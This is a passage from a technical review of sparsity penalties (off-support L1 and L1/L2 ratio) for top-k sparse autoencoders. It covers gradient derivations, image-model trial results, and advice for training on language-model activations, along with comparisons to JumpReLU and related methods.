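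For the ratio, write L₁ and L₂ for the two norms. Raising aⱼ by a small amount raises L₁ by the same amount and L₂ by aⱼ/L₂ times that amount. The quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a_j}\left(\frac{L_1}{L_2}\right) = \frac{1}{L_2} - \frac{L_1 a_j}{L_2^3} = \frac{L_1}{L_2^3}\left(\frac{L_2^2}{L_1} - a_j\right)$$

Gradient descent raises any activation aⱼ above L₂²/L₁ and lowers any below it. In the example, this cutoff is 28/10 = 2.8, so the 4 and the 3 go up and the three 1s go down.

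*DeepHoyer* (Yang, Wen and Li, 2019) derived the same cutoff for the squared ratio, although squaring changes the strength of the gradient. The paper used the squared ratio to remove unneeded weights from image classifiers. *Hoyer regularizer is all you need for ultra low-latency spiking neural networks* (Datta, Liu and Beerel, 2022) applied the squared ratio to activations.

The table compares the two penalties with two other L1 penalties on the same five activations. A positive gradient means descent lowers the activation.

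| Penalty | Value | Gradient for the 4 | For the 3 | For each 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-support L1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ratio | 1.89 | −0.081 | −0.013 | 0.121 |
| Full L1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 on kept activations | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A full L1 penalty also lowers the kept activations, which brings back the shrinkage that top-k was meant to avoid. Jacquier and colleagues compared it with the off-support penalty on Open Images, a large collection of varied photographs, at k = 64. They applied the mask to both penalties, so the only difference was whether the penalty included the kept activations. As λ grew, explained variance fell far more sharply under the full penalty, and the interpretability score reached a lower peak. The comparison covers one dataset and one budget, but the loss of explained variance is expected from the gradients.

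In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) added the penalty in the last row to top-k SAEs on GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. This penalty is nearly the reverse of the off-support penalty, since it lowers the activations the SAE keeps and gives no gradient to the ones it discards. Their experiments therefore do not test the off-support penalty on language models.

### A kept latent can still shrink

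The ratio penalty's cutoff does not depend on k. Take activations (8, 2, 1, 1) with k = 2. The sum is 12 and the squares sum to 70, so the cutoff is 70/12, or about 5.8. The top-k step keeps the 8 and the 2, but the 2 is below the cutoff, so the penalty lowers it along with the discarded activations. This example is calculated from the formula, and Jacquier and colleagues do not report it as a finding.

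It is probably common, though. The number of latents above the cutoff cannot exceed the effective number of active latents, because otherwise their activations would add up to more than L₁. So whenever the effective number is below k, at least one kept latent is below the cutoff. In this example, the effective number is about 2.06, and only one latent is above the cutoff.

How far the 2 would shrink depends on the reconstruction loss, which pushes it back up. If the four activations are rescaled so that their vector has length one, the kept 2 becomes 0.239. If the decoder directions are also perpendicular and fixed, and λ = 0.02, the largest weight that Jacquier and colleagues selected, the gradients of the penalty and the reconstruction loss cancel when this activation has shrunk by about 3%. Weaker latents shrink by a larger percentage. As an activation approaches zero, the ratio's gradient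 with respect to it approaches 1/L₂, so for weak latents the ratio penalty behaves like an ordinary L1 penalty with weight λ/L₂.

In real training the decoder directions aren't fixed. They can change so that the strongest latents reconstruct more of each input, and the total effect on weak latents could then be larger than 3%.

### Why the penalty acts before the selection

The top-k step sets every discarded activation to zero, so a penalty on z would give no gradient to the discarded latents and would only shrink the kept ones. To affect the discarded latents, the penalty has to use the activations from before the selection.

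In the first worked example, with five latents and k = 2, the top-k selection discarded latent 3's activation of 0.9 on the input (2.5, 1.5). If another input in the batch selects latent 3, the latent is batch-active, and the off-support penalty moves its encoder row away from this input and lowers its encoder bias. If the learning rate times λ is 0.01, one plain gradient step on this input reduces the activation from 0.9 to about 0.8.

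The penalty pushes latent 3's activation towards zero whether or not the latent would have been useful, even though the best activation for reconstruction was 0.38. Unlike Gao and colleagues' multi-k loss, the penalty does not depend on the reconstruction.

A latent's encoder row also determines its activation on inputs where the latent is selected. The off-support penalty can therefore shrink kept activations indirectly if those inputs are similar to the ones where the latent is not selected. In the CLIP trial at k = 64, Jacquier and colleagues found that kept activations were almost unchanged on average.

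Neither penalty formula contains the decoder matrix, so neither gives any gradient to the decoder directions, though both give one to the decoder bias b_pre because the encoder subtracts it from the input. The directions train only on the reconstruction loss, so a penalty affects them only by training the encoder, which changes which latents the top-k step keeps and how strongly they activate. For example, a latent might narrowly enter the top k on some unrelated inputs. If the penalty lowers its activation enough to remove it from the top k on those inputs, its direction then trains on the remaining inputs, which are more similar to each other.

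This route can clean up a latent whose weak activations are unrelated to its strong ones. It doesn't remove the reason for mixing features when k is too small. In the earlier example with two features and k = 1, latents along f0 and the diagonal reconstructed better than separate latents. An encoder with its own weights and biases can arrange for exactly one latent to activate on every input that contains a feature:

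| Decoder directions | Activation of first latent | Activation of second latent | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f0 and f1 | ReLU(s₀ − s₁) | s₁ | 0.30 |
| f0 and the diagonal | ReLU(s₀ − s₁) | ReLU(0.71s₀ + 1.41s₁ − 0.71) | 0.05 |

Here s₀ and s₁ are the strengths of the two features, either 0 or 1. In both rows the off-support penalty is zero, and the ratio is 1, its lowest possible value, on every input with an active feature. So neither penalty distinguishes the two solutions at any λ, and the mixed one still has the lower reconstruction loss. This is also a calculation for a tiny case, but it suggests correcting a badly chosen k before adding a penalty.

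### The batch-active mask

If the penalty applied to a latent that no input in the batch selects, it would only push that latent's activation down, and the latent could die.

For example, suppose k = 2 and a batch has two inputs, with activations (4, 3, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 5, 0.5, 2, 0). The top-k step keeps latents 1 and 2 for the first input, and latents 2 and 4 for the second. Latents 1, 2 and 4 are batch-active, so the mask removes latents 3 and 5 from the penalty. The first input's off-support penalty falls from 3 to 1, because only latent 4 still counts.

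The mask also changes the ratio penalty's cutoff. For the first input, the remaining activations are (4, 3, 1), and the cutoff rises from 2.8 to 26/8 = 3.25. The kept activation of 3 is now below the cutoff, so gradient descent lowers it instead of raising it.

Jacquier and colleagues tested the mask by repeating every configuration without it. These are the numbers of dead latents, out of 8,192, for CLIP on Open Images:

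| k | Off-support, with mask | Off-support, no mask | Ratio, with mask | Ratio, no mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 40 | 2,514 | 45 | 801 |
| 64 | 2 | 837 | 11 | 319 |
| 128 | 0 | 423 | 5 | 150 |

At k = 32, removing the mask from the off-support penalty killed nearly a third of the latents, even though the AuxK loss was on in every run. The ablation used only one random seed, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to the seed. Dead latents increased in nearly every other configuration too. One exception was a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labelled images, for which there were no dead latents on ImageNet at k = 64 or k = 128 with or without the mask.

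The damage was smaller at larger k, probably because fewer latents go unselected. With 2,048 inputs per batch and k = 32, the top-k step makes 65,536 selections, an average of eight per latent. At k = 128, the average is 32. For the off-support penalty, a smaller λ can't explain the trend, since the λ used for CLIP on Open Images rose from 0.0006 at k = 32 to 0.001 at k = 128.

The mask excludes only latents that are not selected for any input. If a latent is selected for one input and is active but unselected for 500 others, it gets one gradient from the reconstruction loss and 500 from the off-support penalty.

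Because of the mask, the batch size affects the penalty itself as well as the noise in its gradient. In a batch of one, the batch-active latents are exactly the kept ones, so the off-support penalty is always zero. As the batch grows, the mask includes more of the rarely selected latents, and the penalty applies to more of the discarded activations.

### The training recipe

Jacquier and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on image embeddings, each a single vector summarising one image. The embeddings came from CLIP, the similar model SigLIP2 and the supervised ViT. The images came from ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images, and a subset of Open Images, with about 507,000.

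| Setting | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Latents | 8,192 |
| k | 32, 64 or 128 |
| Batch size | 2,048 |
| Training length | 50 epochs (passes through the data) |
| Warm-up without the penalty | First 10 epochs |
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.0001, gradient norm clipped at 1 |
| AuxK weight α | 1/32 |
| Selected λ, off-support penalty | 0.00008 to 0.001 |
| Selected λ, ratio penalty | 0.0002 to 0.02 |
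| Seeds per configuration | 3 |

The warm-up lets the SAE learn a useful reconstruction before the penalty starts. Training on ImageNet for 50 epochs takes about 31,000 steps, and the first 6,300 or so have no penalty. Training on Open Images takes about 12,400 steps, and the warm-up lasts for the first 2,500.

The value of λ was chosen separately for each combination of image model, dataset, k and penalty. The chosen value had the highest mean interpretability score on validation data among those whose reconstruction error was no worse than the unpenalised SAE's.

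The best off-support weight does not change consistently with k. For CLIP on Open Images it rose with k, but for the ViT on the same images it fell from 0.001 at k = 32 to 0.0004 at k = 128. A value found at one k is therefore only a starting point for the search at another. The search can be fairly coarse, because on Open Images at k = 64 the score improved over a broad range of λ.

### What to retune for token activations

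The first thing to change is λ, because its effect depends on the scale of the inputs. If all activation vectors become c times longer, the reconstruction error grows by a factor of c² and the off-support penalty by a factor of c, while the ratio penalty stays the same. To keep the same balance, the off-support weight must grow by a factor of c and the ratio weight by c². The right λ also depends on how the error is defined. The formula above sums the squared error over dimensions, so an implementation that averages it would need a λ smaller by a factor of d, which is 768 for GPT-2.

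Tokens also differ greatly in scale. Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layers of ten language models, 70–99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few positions in the text. If one token's vector is 100 times longer than the others and its activations are 100 times larger, it counts 10,000 times as much as another token in the reconstruction error, 100 times as much in the off-support penalty, and the same in the ratio penalty. No single λ therefore gives the same balance between error and penalty on that token as on ordinary ones.

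The simplest remedy is to centre each token's vector and scale it to length one before training, as Gao and colleagues did. Another is to drop tokens with extreme norms. For a set of published SAEs on Qwen models, Delisle and Tan removed tokens whose norm was more than 5, 10 or 20 times the median. Each cutoff removed only about 0.8% of tokens, but the SAEs' reported error then almost matched their error outside the dominant direction. Dropping just the first token of each text is less reliable. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

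Massive activations also make the rule for selecting λ less reliable. Delisle and Tan's SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. On activations like these, a penalty could badly degrade the reconstruction of ordinary content and still pass a test of total explained variance. The reconstruction condition should use normalised activations or leave out the dominant direction. The rule's interpretability score also needs to be replaced, because it compares images.

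The batch size should grow with the number of latents. An SAE with 131,000 latents and k = 64, trained on batches of 4,096 tokens, selects each latent only about twice per batch on average. The mask would then exclude many latents most of the time, so the penalty would seldom apply to them. The image trials at k = 32 averaged eight selections per latent, and matching that would take about 16,000 tokens per batch. The tokens should also come from many different texts, because neighbouring tokens tend to share topics and so probably activate many of the same latents. If several processors share a batch, they should combine their selections before computing the mask.

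SAEs on language models often see each token only once, so the warm-up needs to be converted from epochs to steps. The equivalent warm-up omits the penalty for the first fifth of training. The AuxK weight of 1/32 is a reasonable starting value because Gao and colleagues used it on language models, but dead latents should be monitored once the penalty begins.

Both penalties also increase the compute needed to train wide SAEs. In an ordinary top-k SAE, only k latents per token pass a reconstruction gradient back to the encoder, and efficient code can skip the rest. With the ratio penalty, every batch-active latent with a positive activation passes a gradient back, and with the off-support penalty, every discarded latent does too. The added compute is small at 8,192 latents but could be large at 131,000.

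## What the two penalties changed in trials on image models

In the trial by Jacquier and colleagues, the off-support penalty made the images that activate a latent more similar to one another, with almost no change in explained variance. The ratio penalty had a smaller effect on similarity but concentrated more of each reconstruction in the strongest latents. The trial is weaker evidence that people would find the latents easier to understand, because its main score uses the same image model that produced the SAE's inputs to measure similarity.

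### The comparison and its main score

Jacquier and colleagues tested the penalties in 18 configurations, combining three image models (CLIP, SigLIP2 and the ViT), two datasets (ImageNet and Open Images) and three values of k. For each configuration, they trained an ordinary top-k SAE, one with the off-support penalty and one with the ratio penalty, each from three random seeds, for a total of 162 SAEs. The figures below are averages over the seeds. All except those for class purity and probing come from held-out test images (100,000 from ImageNet and 126,020 from Open Images).

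The main measure is the monosemanticity score, which Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. A latent scores highly if the images that activate it are similar. The calculation first rescales the latent's activations to run from 0 to 1. It then takes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of images and averages these similarities, giving more weight to pairs that both activate the latent strongly:

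$$MS_j = \frac{\sum_{i<i'} w_{ij}\,w_{i'j}\,s_{ii'}}{\sum_{i<i'} w_{ij}\,w_{i'j}}$$

Here wᵢⱼ is the rescaled activation of latent j on image i, after the top-k step, and sᵢᵢ′ is the similarity between images i and i′.

Suppose a latent activates on three images at strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The first two images have a similarity of 0.8, and the third has a similarity of 0.2 with the first and 0.3 with the second. The three pairs have weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, so the score is 0.435/0.65, or about 0.67. If the latent stopped activating on the third image, its score would rise to 0.8. The off-support penalty could raise scores by removing weak activations on unrelated images while keeping the strong ones.

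### Large, typical and null effects

The three configurations in this table cover the range of results.

| Image model, dataset, k | Score: no penalty | Off-support | Ratio | Explained variance: no penalty | Off-support | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT, Open Images, 32 | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.265 | 0.659 | 0.658 | 0.683 |
| CLIP, ImageNet, 64 | 0.464 | 0.505 | 0.483 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.826 |
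| SigLIP2, ImageNet, 64 | 0.576 | 0.591 | 0.575 | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.830 |

The off-support penalty raised the mean score in all 18 configurations, by 0.008 to 0.128, with a median gain of about 0.03. The median latent's score also rose every time, so a few greatly improved latents can't account for the result. The ratio penalty usually raised the mean score, but its median gain was under 0.01. With this penalty, the mean for SigLIP2 on ImageNet fell very slightly at k = 32 and k = 64. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.003, so most of the off-support gains are far too large to be seed noise.

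Reducing the budget also raises the score, so the effect of halving k helps show whether a gain of 0.03 matters. By this standard, the effect of the off-support penalty is substantial. SAEs with this penalty and k = 64 scored higher than ordinary SAEs with k = 32 in five of the six combinations of image model and dataset. At k = 128 they scored higher than ordinary SAEs with k = 64 in four of the six. Halving k in an ordinary SAE lowered explained variance by 0.03 to 0.07, whereas the off-support penalty hardly changed it. The ratio penalty matched the effect of halving k in only one of the twelve comparisons.

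Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 most strongly activating images for each of two latents (or ordinary neurons) and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Over 1,000 pairs, the majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was only 56% for the 126 pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with so few pairs. Sixteen of the 18 off-support gains are 0.1 or less, so a person who saw one typical latent before and after such a change might not notice a difference. However, an average gain of 0.03 could also come from large improvements in a minority of latents.

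Jacquier and colleagues looked for such improvements by eye, using the ViT on ImageNet at k = 32. They ranked each SAE's latents by score and compared those of equal rank. At rank 100, the latent scored 0.688 in the ordinary SAE and 0.805 in the off-support SAE. The ordinary SAE's latent had less coherent images at its weakest activations than at its strongest, while the off-support SAE's latent kept the same main concept throughout. Most of the other ranks they show were fixed in advance, every 50 from 150 to 350, which guards against hand-picking. But all these latents are among the best 5% of 8,192, and the ViT had the largest gains, so the pictures are weak evidence about a typical latent in a typical configuration.

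### Scoring with the image model under study

Pach and colleagues computed the similarity between images mainly with a separate image model, DINOv2. Jacquier and colleagues used the model whose embeddings the SAE reconstructs, so an SAE trained on CLIP is scored with CLIP's similarities. This favours the SAE, because a latent activates strongly on embeddings that point in a particular direction, and embeddings that share a strong component are similar by definition. If CLIP placed all photographs with a white border close together, a latent that fired on them could get a high score even though a person would see unrelated scenes.

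Every SAE in a configuration has the same advantage, so that advantage alone doesn't explain the gap between penalised and ordinary SAEs. But a penalty that makes latents fire on more compact regions of the embedding space would raise the score whether or not those regions meant anything to people. Scoring the same SAEs with DINOv2 would be a simple way to check for this.

The scores also depend on the choice of image model. A latent whose activations were unrelated to the content of the images would score close to the average similarity of all image pairs. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that this average was 0.52 for a version of CLIP and 0.07 for DINOv3. Similarly, CLIP's raw neurons scored about 0.48 when Pach and colleagues measured similarity with CLIP and about 0.01 when they used DINOv2. Jacquier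 and colleagues do not report this average for any of their image models, but it must have been lower than 0.48 in the penalty trial, since the ordinary CLIP SAEs had mean scores as low as 0.360.

Without the floor, scores from different image models are not comparable, and percentage gains mean little. The SigLIP2 SAEs' higher score at k = 64 (0.576, against 0.239 for the ViT SAEs) does not necessarily mean they are more interpretable. Differences within a configuration remain valid because both scores have the same floor.

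Filus and Pokuciński propose an alternative score that uses no image embeddings and instead counts two images as similar if they activate many of the same latents. Across the latents of their top-k SAEs, the rank correlation between this score and the embedding-based one was 0.77 to 0.92 for DINOv3 and 0.47 to 0.86 for CLIP. The alternative would not be a neutral way to evaluate a sparsity penalty either, because the penalty directly changes which latents are active together.

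There is also more general evidence against relying on one score. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted automated explanation scoring to images by giving the language models captions of image patches. They checked this measure in a user study and compared it with standard measures, including the monosemanticity score. The standard measures did not correlate with the new measure or with one another. Their SAEs decompose embeddings of image patches rather than whole images, so the result may not carry over exactly. But it means a higher monosemanticity score does not guarantee better explanations.

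### Class purity

ImageNet's labels provide a more independent check. For each latent, Jacquier and colleagues found the most common class among the images that activate it. Binary purity is the share of activating images that belong to this class, and weighted purity is the same share weighted by activation strength. For example, if a latent activates on ten images and the most common class is goldfish, with four images, its binary purity is 0.4. If those four images supply 60% of the total activation, its weighted purity is 0.6.

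These are the averages over active latents at k = 64:

| Image model | Binary: no penalty | Off-support | Ratio | Weighted: no penalty | Off-support | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 0.150 | 0.207 | 0.164 | 0.226 | 0.302 | 0.252 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.240 | 0.267 | 0.242 | 0.331 | 0.359 | 0.335 |
| ViT | 0.127 | 0.174 | 0.156 | 0.312 | 0.373 | 0.342 |

The off-support penalty raised both kinds of purity for every image model and budget. The largest gain was in binary purity for the ViT at k = 32, which rose from 0.244 to 0.384. The ratio penalty again had smaller effects, and for SigLIP2 they were close to zero. The ranking of the two penalties therefore doesn't depend on the similarity score. The purity results also confirm that monosemanticity scores from different image models are not comparable. At k = 32, the ordinary ViT SAE had a much lower monosemanticity score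 than the SigLIP2 SAE (0.346 against 0.586) but a higher weighted purity (0.417 against 0.358).

Jacquier and colleagues measured purity on the validation images they used to choose λ, because ImageNet's test labels are not public. They argue that this is harmless because the choice of λ used no labels. That seems right, since they tuned only one number per configuration on 50,000 images.

A bigger problem is that purity depends on how often a latent fires. The validation set has about 50 images per class. At k = 64 an average latent fires on about 390 images in total, so its binary purity could not exceed about 0.13 even if it fired on every image of its class. The averages in the table can be higher because many latents fire less often. A good latent for fur, which fires on many kinds of animal, would have low purity. Narrow latents therefore score higher, and a penalty could raise purity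 by making latents narrower without making them clearer.

Both measures also consider only the images on which a latent fires, so missing half the images that show its concept doesn't in itself lower a latent's scores. This is a concern because the off-support penalty discourages latents from firing. If it encouraged feature absorption, where a general latent stops firing whenever a more specific one is active, both scores could improve. The evaluation lacks a test of recall, which is the fraction of images containing a concept that activate the latent that supposedly represents it.

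A control with an untrained decoder would also help. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs on satellite data with one that kept its decoder directions random and trained only the encoder. Latents from both kinds of SAE matched far fewer known concepts, such as water or cropland, than raw embedding dimensions did. Training the decoder clearly improved only the reconstruction. Sparse firing alone can therefore make latents look selective. Neither penalty gives a gradient to the decoder directions, so adding the penalties to SAEs with random directions would show how much of the gain comes from better directions and how much from the encoder firing more selectively.

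### Transfer between datasets and dead latents

The gains largely held when Jacquier and colleagues tested the ImageNet SAEs on Open Images and the Open Images SAEs on ImageNet, without retraining. The SAEs trained with the off-support penalty scored higher than the ordinary ones in all 18 cases. For CLIP at k = 64, for example, the penalty raised the ImageNet SAE's score on Open Images from 0.427 to 0.460. The ratio penalty lowered the score slightly in five cases, all with SigLIP2, and raised it in the rest. Explained variance on the new dataset changed by no more than 0.006 with the off-support penalty and rose by up to 0.042 with the ratio penalty.

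The transfer results also show that more or different training data can matter as much as the penalty. On Open Images, ordinary SAEs trained on ImageNet scored higher than ordinary SAEs trained on Open Images itself, for every image model and budget. In five of the nine cases, they also scored higher than the off-support SAEs trained on Open Images. The ImageNet SAEs had trained on about two and a half times as many images, for two and a half times as many steps, so the ordinary Open Images SAEs may not have trained for long enough.

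The number of dead latents changed little in absolute terms. With the batch-active mask in place, no configuration averaged more than 260 dead latents out of 8,192, or about 3%. The off-support penalty often reduced the number, most clearly for SigLIP2 on Open Images at k = 128, where it fell from 69 to 9. The ratio penalty tended to increase it, for instance from 140 to 254 for SigLIP2 on Open Images at k = 64. Jacquier and colleagues attribute the increase to activations concentrating on fewer latents, so that others are selected less often.

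### What the ratio penalty does better

Using CLIP on ImageNet with k = 64, Jacquier and colleagues sorted each image's activations from largest to smallest and averaged them across images at each rank. The off-support penalty left the first 64 almost unchanged and suppressed the rest. The ratio penalty made the largest activation much larger and made the activations after it decrease faster with rank.

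These shapes explain what happens when a user changes the number of latents kept after training. With fewer latents than in training, only the ratio penalty improved reconstruction, and its advantage grew as the number fell. The off-support SAE did no better than the ordinary one because the activations it kept were nearly the same. With more latents than in training, the ordinary SAE's error rose because it added activations that had not been fitted in training. Both penalties kept the error almost flat because the additional activations were close to zero. The extra latents therefore did no harm, but they added no useful detail either.

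The ratio penalty also improved classification from only a few activations. Jacquier and colleagues kept the strongest activations of each image, from one up to 32, and trained a linear classifier on them to identify the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their summary score was the area under the accuracy curve divided by 32, which is close to the average accuracy over these budgets. The ratio penalty raised this score for every image model and every k, and for CLIP it rose from about 0.6 to about 0.7. The gain was mostly at very small budgets. With 32 activations, the CLIP classifiers were almost equally accurate (0.809 without the penalty and 0.815 with it), and with the complete code there was no visible difference. The off-support penalty had no effect in this test.

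Each image keeps its own strongest latents, so the classifier may use thousands of latents across the dataset. In sparse probing on language models, by contrast, the classifier uses the same few latents for every input. The result shows that an image's class depends on fewer active latents, but not that any one latent represents a class.

A more concentrated code also does not necessarily have cleaner features. In the earlier example with two features, the mixed latent reconstructs both with a single activation, which is as concentrated as a code can be. Such mixing could explain some of the ratio penalty's advantage at small budgets. That would fit the penalty's modest gains in monosemanticity, but the trial included no measure of mixing to confirm it.

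### Is there really no cost to reconstruction?

Jacquier and colleagues conclude that both penalties improve interpretability without worsening reconstruction. Their rule for choosing λ partly guarantees this result, because they picked the value with the highest monosemanticity score from only those that kept the validation error no higher than the ordinary SAE's.

On test images that were not used to choose the penalty weight, explained variance with the off-support penalty was between 0.001 lower and 0.005 higher than without it. In all 18 configurations, then, some weight improved the score with practically no loss of explained variance. An arbitrary weight may still reduce explained variance, and so may a weight chosen on one model and used on another.

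The ratio penalty did better than the rule required, raising explained variance in every configuration, by up to 0.024 for the ViT. This is odd because an ordinary top-k SAE has the same architecture and trains for reconstruction without a competing penalty, so in principle it could have learned the same weights. Either the penalty reduced overfitting, or the ordinary SAEs did not reach their best possible solution. The second possibility fits the finding that SAEs trained for longer on ImageNet did better on Open Images.

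The penalised SAEs had one setting tuned for each configuration, while the ordinary SAEs had none, so it is unclear how strong a baseline the ordinary SAEs are. A fairer comparison would use as many training runs for the ordinary SAEs, varying their learning rate and training length. Some of the penalties' benefit might then disappear, most probably the gains in explained variance.

Explained variance is also the trial's only measure of reconstruction quality. Even a small reconstruction error can affect information that matters for later use, as GPT-4's loss on reconstructed activations showed. For CLIP, one could test this by classifying images from the reconstructed embeddings and comparing the accuracy with that from the original embeddings. The trial's classifiers took the latents as input instead, so their accuracy doesn't measure how useful the reconstructions are.

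### L0, retraining and interventions

The trial fixes k but does not report L0. L0 can fall below k if a penalty pushes so many activations to zero that fewer than k remain positive on some images, because the top-k step keeps only positive activations. Latents then fire less often, which tends to raise purity and the monosemanticity score. In Pach and colleagues' SAEs, whose L0 was measured, the mean score rose from 0.07 at k = 50 to 0.16 at k = 20.

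The off-support penalty is unlikely to have lowered L0 much on CLIP at k = 64, since the average kept activations barely changed. But Jacquier and colleagues show this activation profile only for CLIP, and the largest gains were on the ViT. The ratio penalty is more likely to have lowered L0 because it shrinks the weaker kept activations. Equal reconstruction with fewer active latents would still be an improvement in sparsity, but it wouldn't show that the latents are cleaner at the same sparsity.

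The trial also does not test whether the same latents come back with a new seed. The small standard deviations show only that the average scores are reproducible, and two SAEs can have equal averages without sharing many latents. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) ran such a test on the image model DINOv2, retraining top-k SAEs with different seeds, and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 between their directions after the best one-to-one matching.

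For one visual comparison, Jacquier and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE and an off-support SAE from the same seed and examined latent 4671 in both. It represented the same concept in each, and its score rose from 0.528 to 0.865 with the off-support penalty. This shows how the penalty can reshape one latent, but it isn't evidence of stability, because both SAEs started from identical weights and the latent might not exist under another seed. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) makes the same objection to another method's stability results and argues that runs with a shared initialisation cannot show that the method makes SAEs more stable.

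The trial also includes no interventions, so it can't show whether the penalised latents are more useful for changing what a model does. Pach and colleagues tested an intervention by placing an SAE inside LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and fixing one latent at a high value. When LLaVA described a blank white image in one word, the word's average similarity to the images that activate the chosen latent rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, correct pairs of image and class name average 0.283. Repeating the test on SAEs trained with and without a penalty would show whether higher scores bring better control.

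Filus and Pokuciński offer indirect evidence that they might. They removed the latents that mattered most to a classifier for one class and measured how far its accuracy on that class fell. Across 18 SAEs for each image model, removing a single latent tended to reduce accuracy more in SAEs with a higher mean monosemanticity score, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88. However, those SAEs differed in k, width and design, and a smaller k could have caused both the higher scores and the larger falls. A penalty that raises the score at a fixed k therefore might not lead to larger falls.

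The penalty trial used one embedding per image, and none of its SAEs saw activations from a language model.

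## Penalties and constraints tried on language model SAEs

A limited search of preprints posted since June 2026 found no test of the off-support or ratio penalty on language model activations. Jacquier and colleagues suggest extending both penalties to BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs as future work. Researchers still commonly train top-k SAEs for language models without an added sparsity penalty, as in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

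The closest evidence comes from three studies that penalised other quantities. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty on the activations that pass the threshold. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) penalised decoder directions that a second, smaller SAE can easily reconstruct. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) penalised overlap between decoder directions.

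| Method | Penalised quantity | SAE and model | Interpretability | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JumpReLU | Kept activations | JumpReLU, Gemma-2-2b | Better probing than BatchTopK at high L0 | Not compared on Gemma |
| MetaSAEs | Decoder directions that are easy to reconstruct | BatchTopK, GPT-2 large | Explanation score rose from 0.230 to 0.248 | Error rose 9.3% |
| MetaSAEs | The same | BatchTopK, Gemma 2 9B | Explanation score rose 8.6% | Error rose 8.2% |
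| Orthogonality penalty | Overlap between decoder directions | Top-k, Gemma 2 2B | No significant change in explanation matching | No significant change in the model's maths accuracy |

### JumpReLU's penalty on kept activations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained their JumpReLU SAEs with a method developed at Anthropic, which uses the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \sum_j \tanh\left(c\,a_j\,\|d_j\|_2\right)$$

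Here aⱼ is the activation of latent j after the threshold, dⱼ is its decoder direction, and c is 4 in the language model runs. For a direction of length one, an activation of 0.1 adds 0.38 to the penalty, an activation of 0.5 adds 0.96, and any activation above 1 adds almost exactly 1. The penalty therefore roughly counts the active latents. Its gradient is about 3.4 at an activation of 0.1 but only 0.005 at an activation of 1, so it barely shrinks strong activations, unlike an L1 penalty.

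JumpReLU sets activations below the threshold to zero, so they add nothing to the penalty. The off-support penalty, by contrast, applies only to activations that the SAE discards. The JumpReLU loss also has a term that raises the pre-activations of dead latents towards their thresholds.

In the toy model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the weight λ of this penalty. L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of λ instead of falling steadily as λ rose, and the decoder directions were least similar to each other in that range. A trainer could therefore set λ imprecisely and still get about the right L0, whereas a top-k SAE uses whatever k the trainer chooses.

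A simple calculation suggests why. If a feature has strength 1 and its latent has the correct direction, dropping the latent adds 1 to the squared error and saves at most λ, so any λ well below 1 leaves the latent active. A latent that fires without its feature adds to both the error and the penalty, so even a small λ discourages it. Language models probably have features of many different strengths, some very weak, so L0 might change more smoothly with λ in SAEs trained on them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated the plateau only in the toy model.

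The off-support penalty does not provide a comparable way to find the right L0, because it does not penalize kept latents, no matter how little they improve the reconstruction.

### Why JumpReLU probes better at high L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, using 1 billion tokens for each, and scored them by sparse probing with 16 latents. Both designs did poorly at low L0. At high L0, the JumpReLU SAEs did much better, and their decoder directions were less similar to one another than those of the BatchTopK SAEs.

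They suggest this is because JumpReLU can set a separate threshold for each latent. Suppose one latent has an activation of 5 when its feature is present and up to 2 from interference when it is absent. For a second latent, the corresponding values are 1 and 0.3. A threshold of 3 for the first latent and 0.6 for the second separates presence from absence. With a shared threshold of 0.6, the first latent also fires on interference, and with a shared threshold of 3, the second never fires.

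A BatchTopK SAE can partly make up for this with its encoder biases. Lowering the first latent's bias by 2 stops it from firing on interference at a threshold of 0.6, but also lowers its genuine activation from 5 to 3. JumpReLU can instead raise that latent's threshold and leave the activation at 5. The trained SAEs were consistent with this explanation. Their encoder biases varied much more under BatchTopK than under JumpReLU, and the JumpReLU thresholds spread further apart as L0 rose.

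They don't establish it, though, because the two designs differ in other ways. JumpReLU has a sparsity penalty and a different method for reviving dead latents. Its thresholds also receive gradients during training, unlike BatchTopK's cutoff. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think this helps JumpReLU coordinate the thresholds with its other weights. Training a JumpReLU SAE with the same penalty but one shared threshold would show how much the separate thresholds matter.

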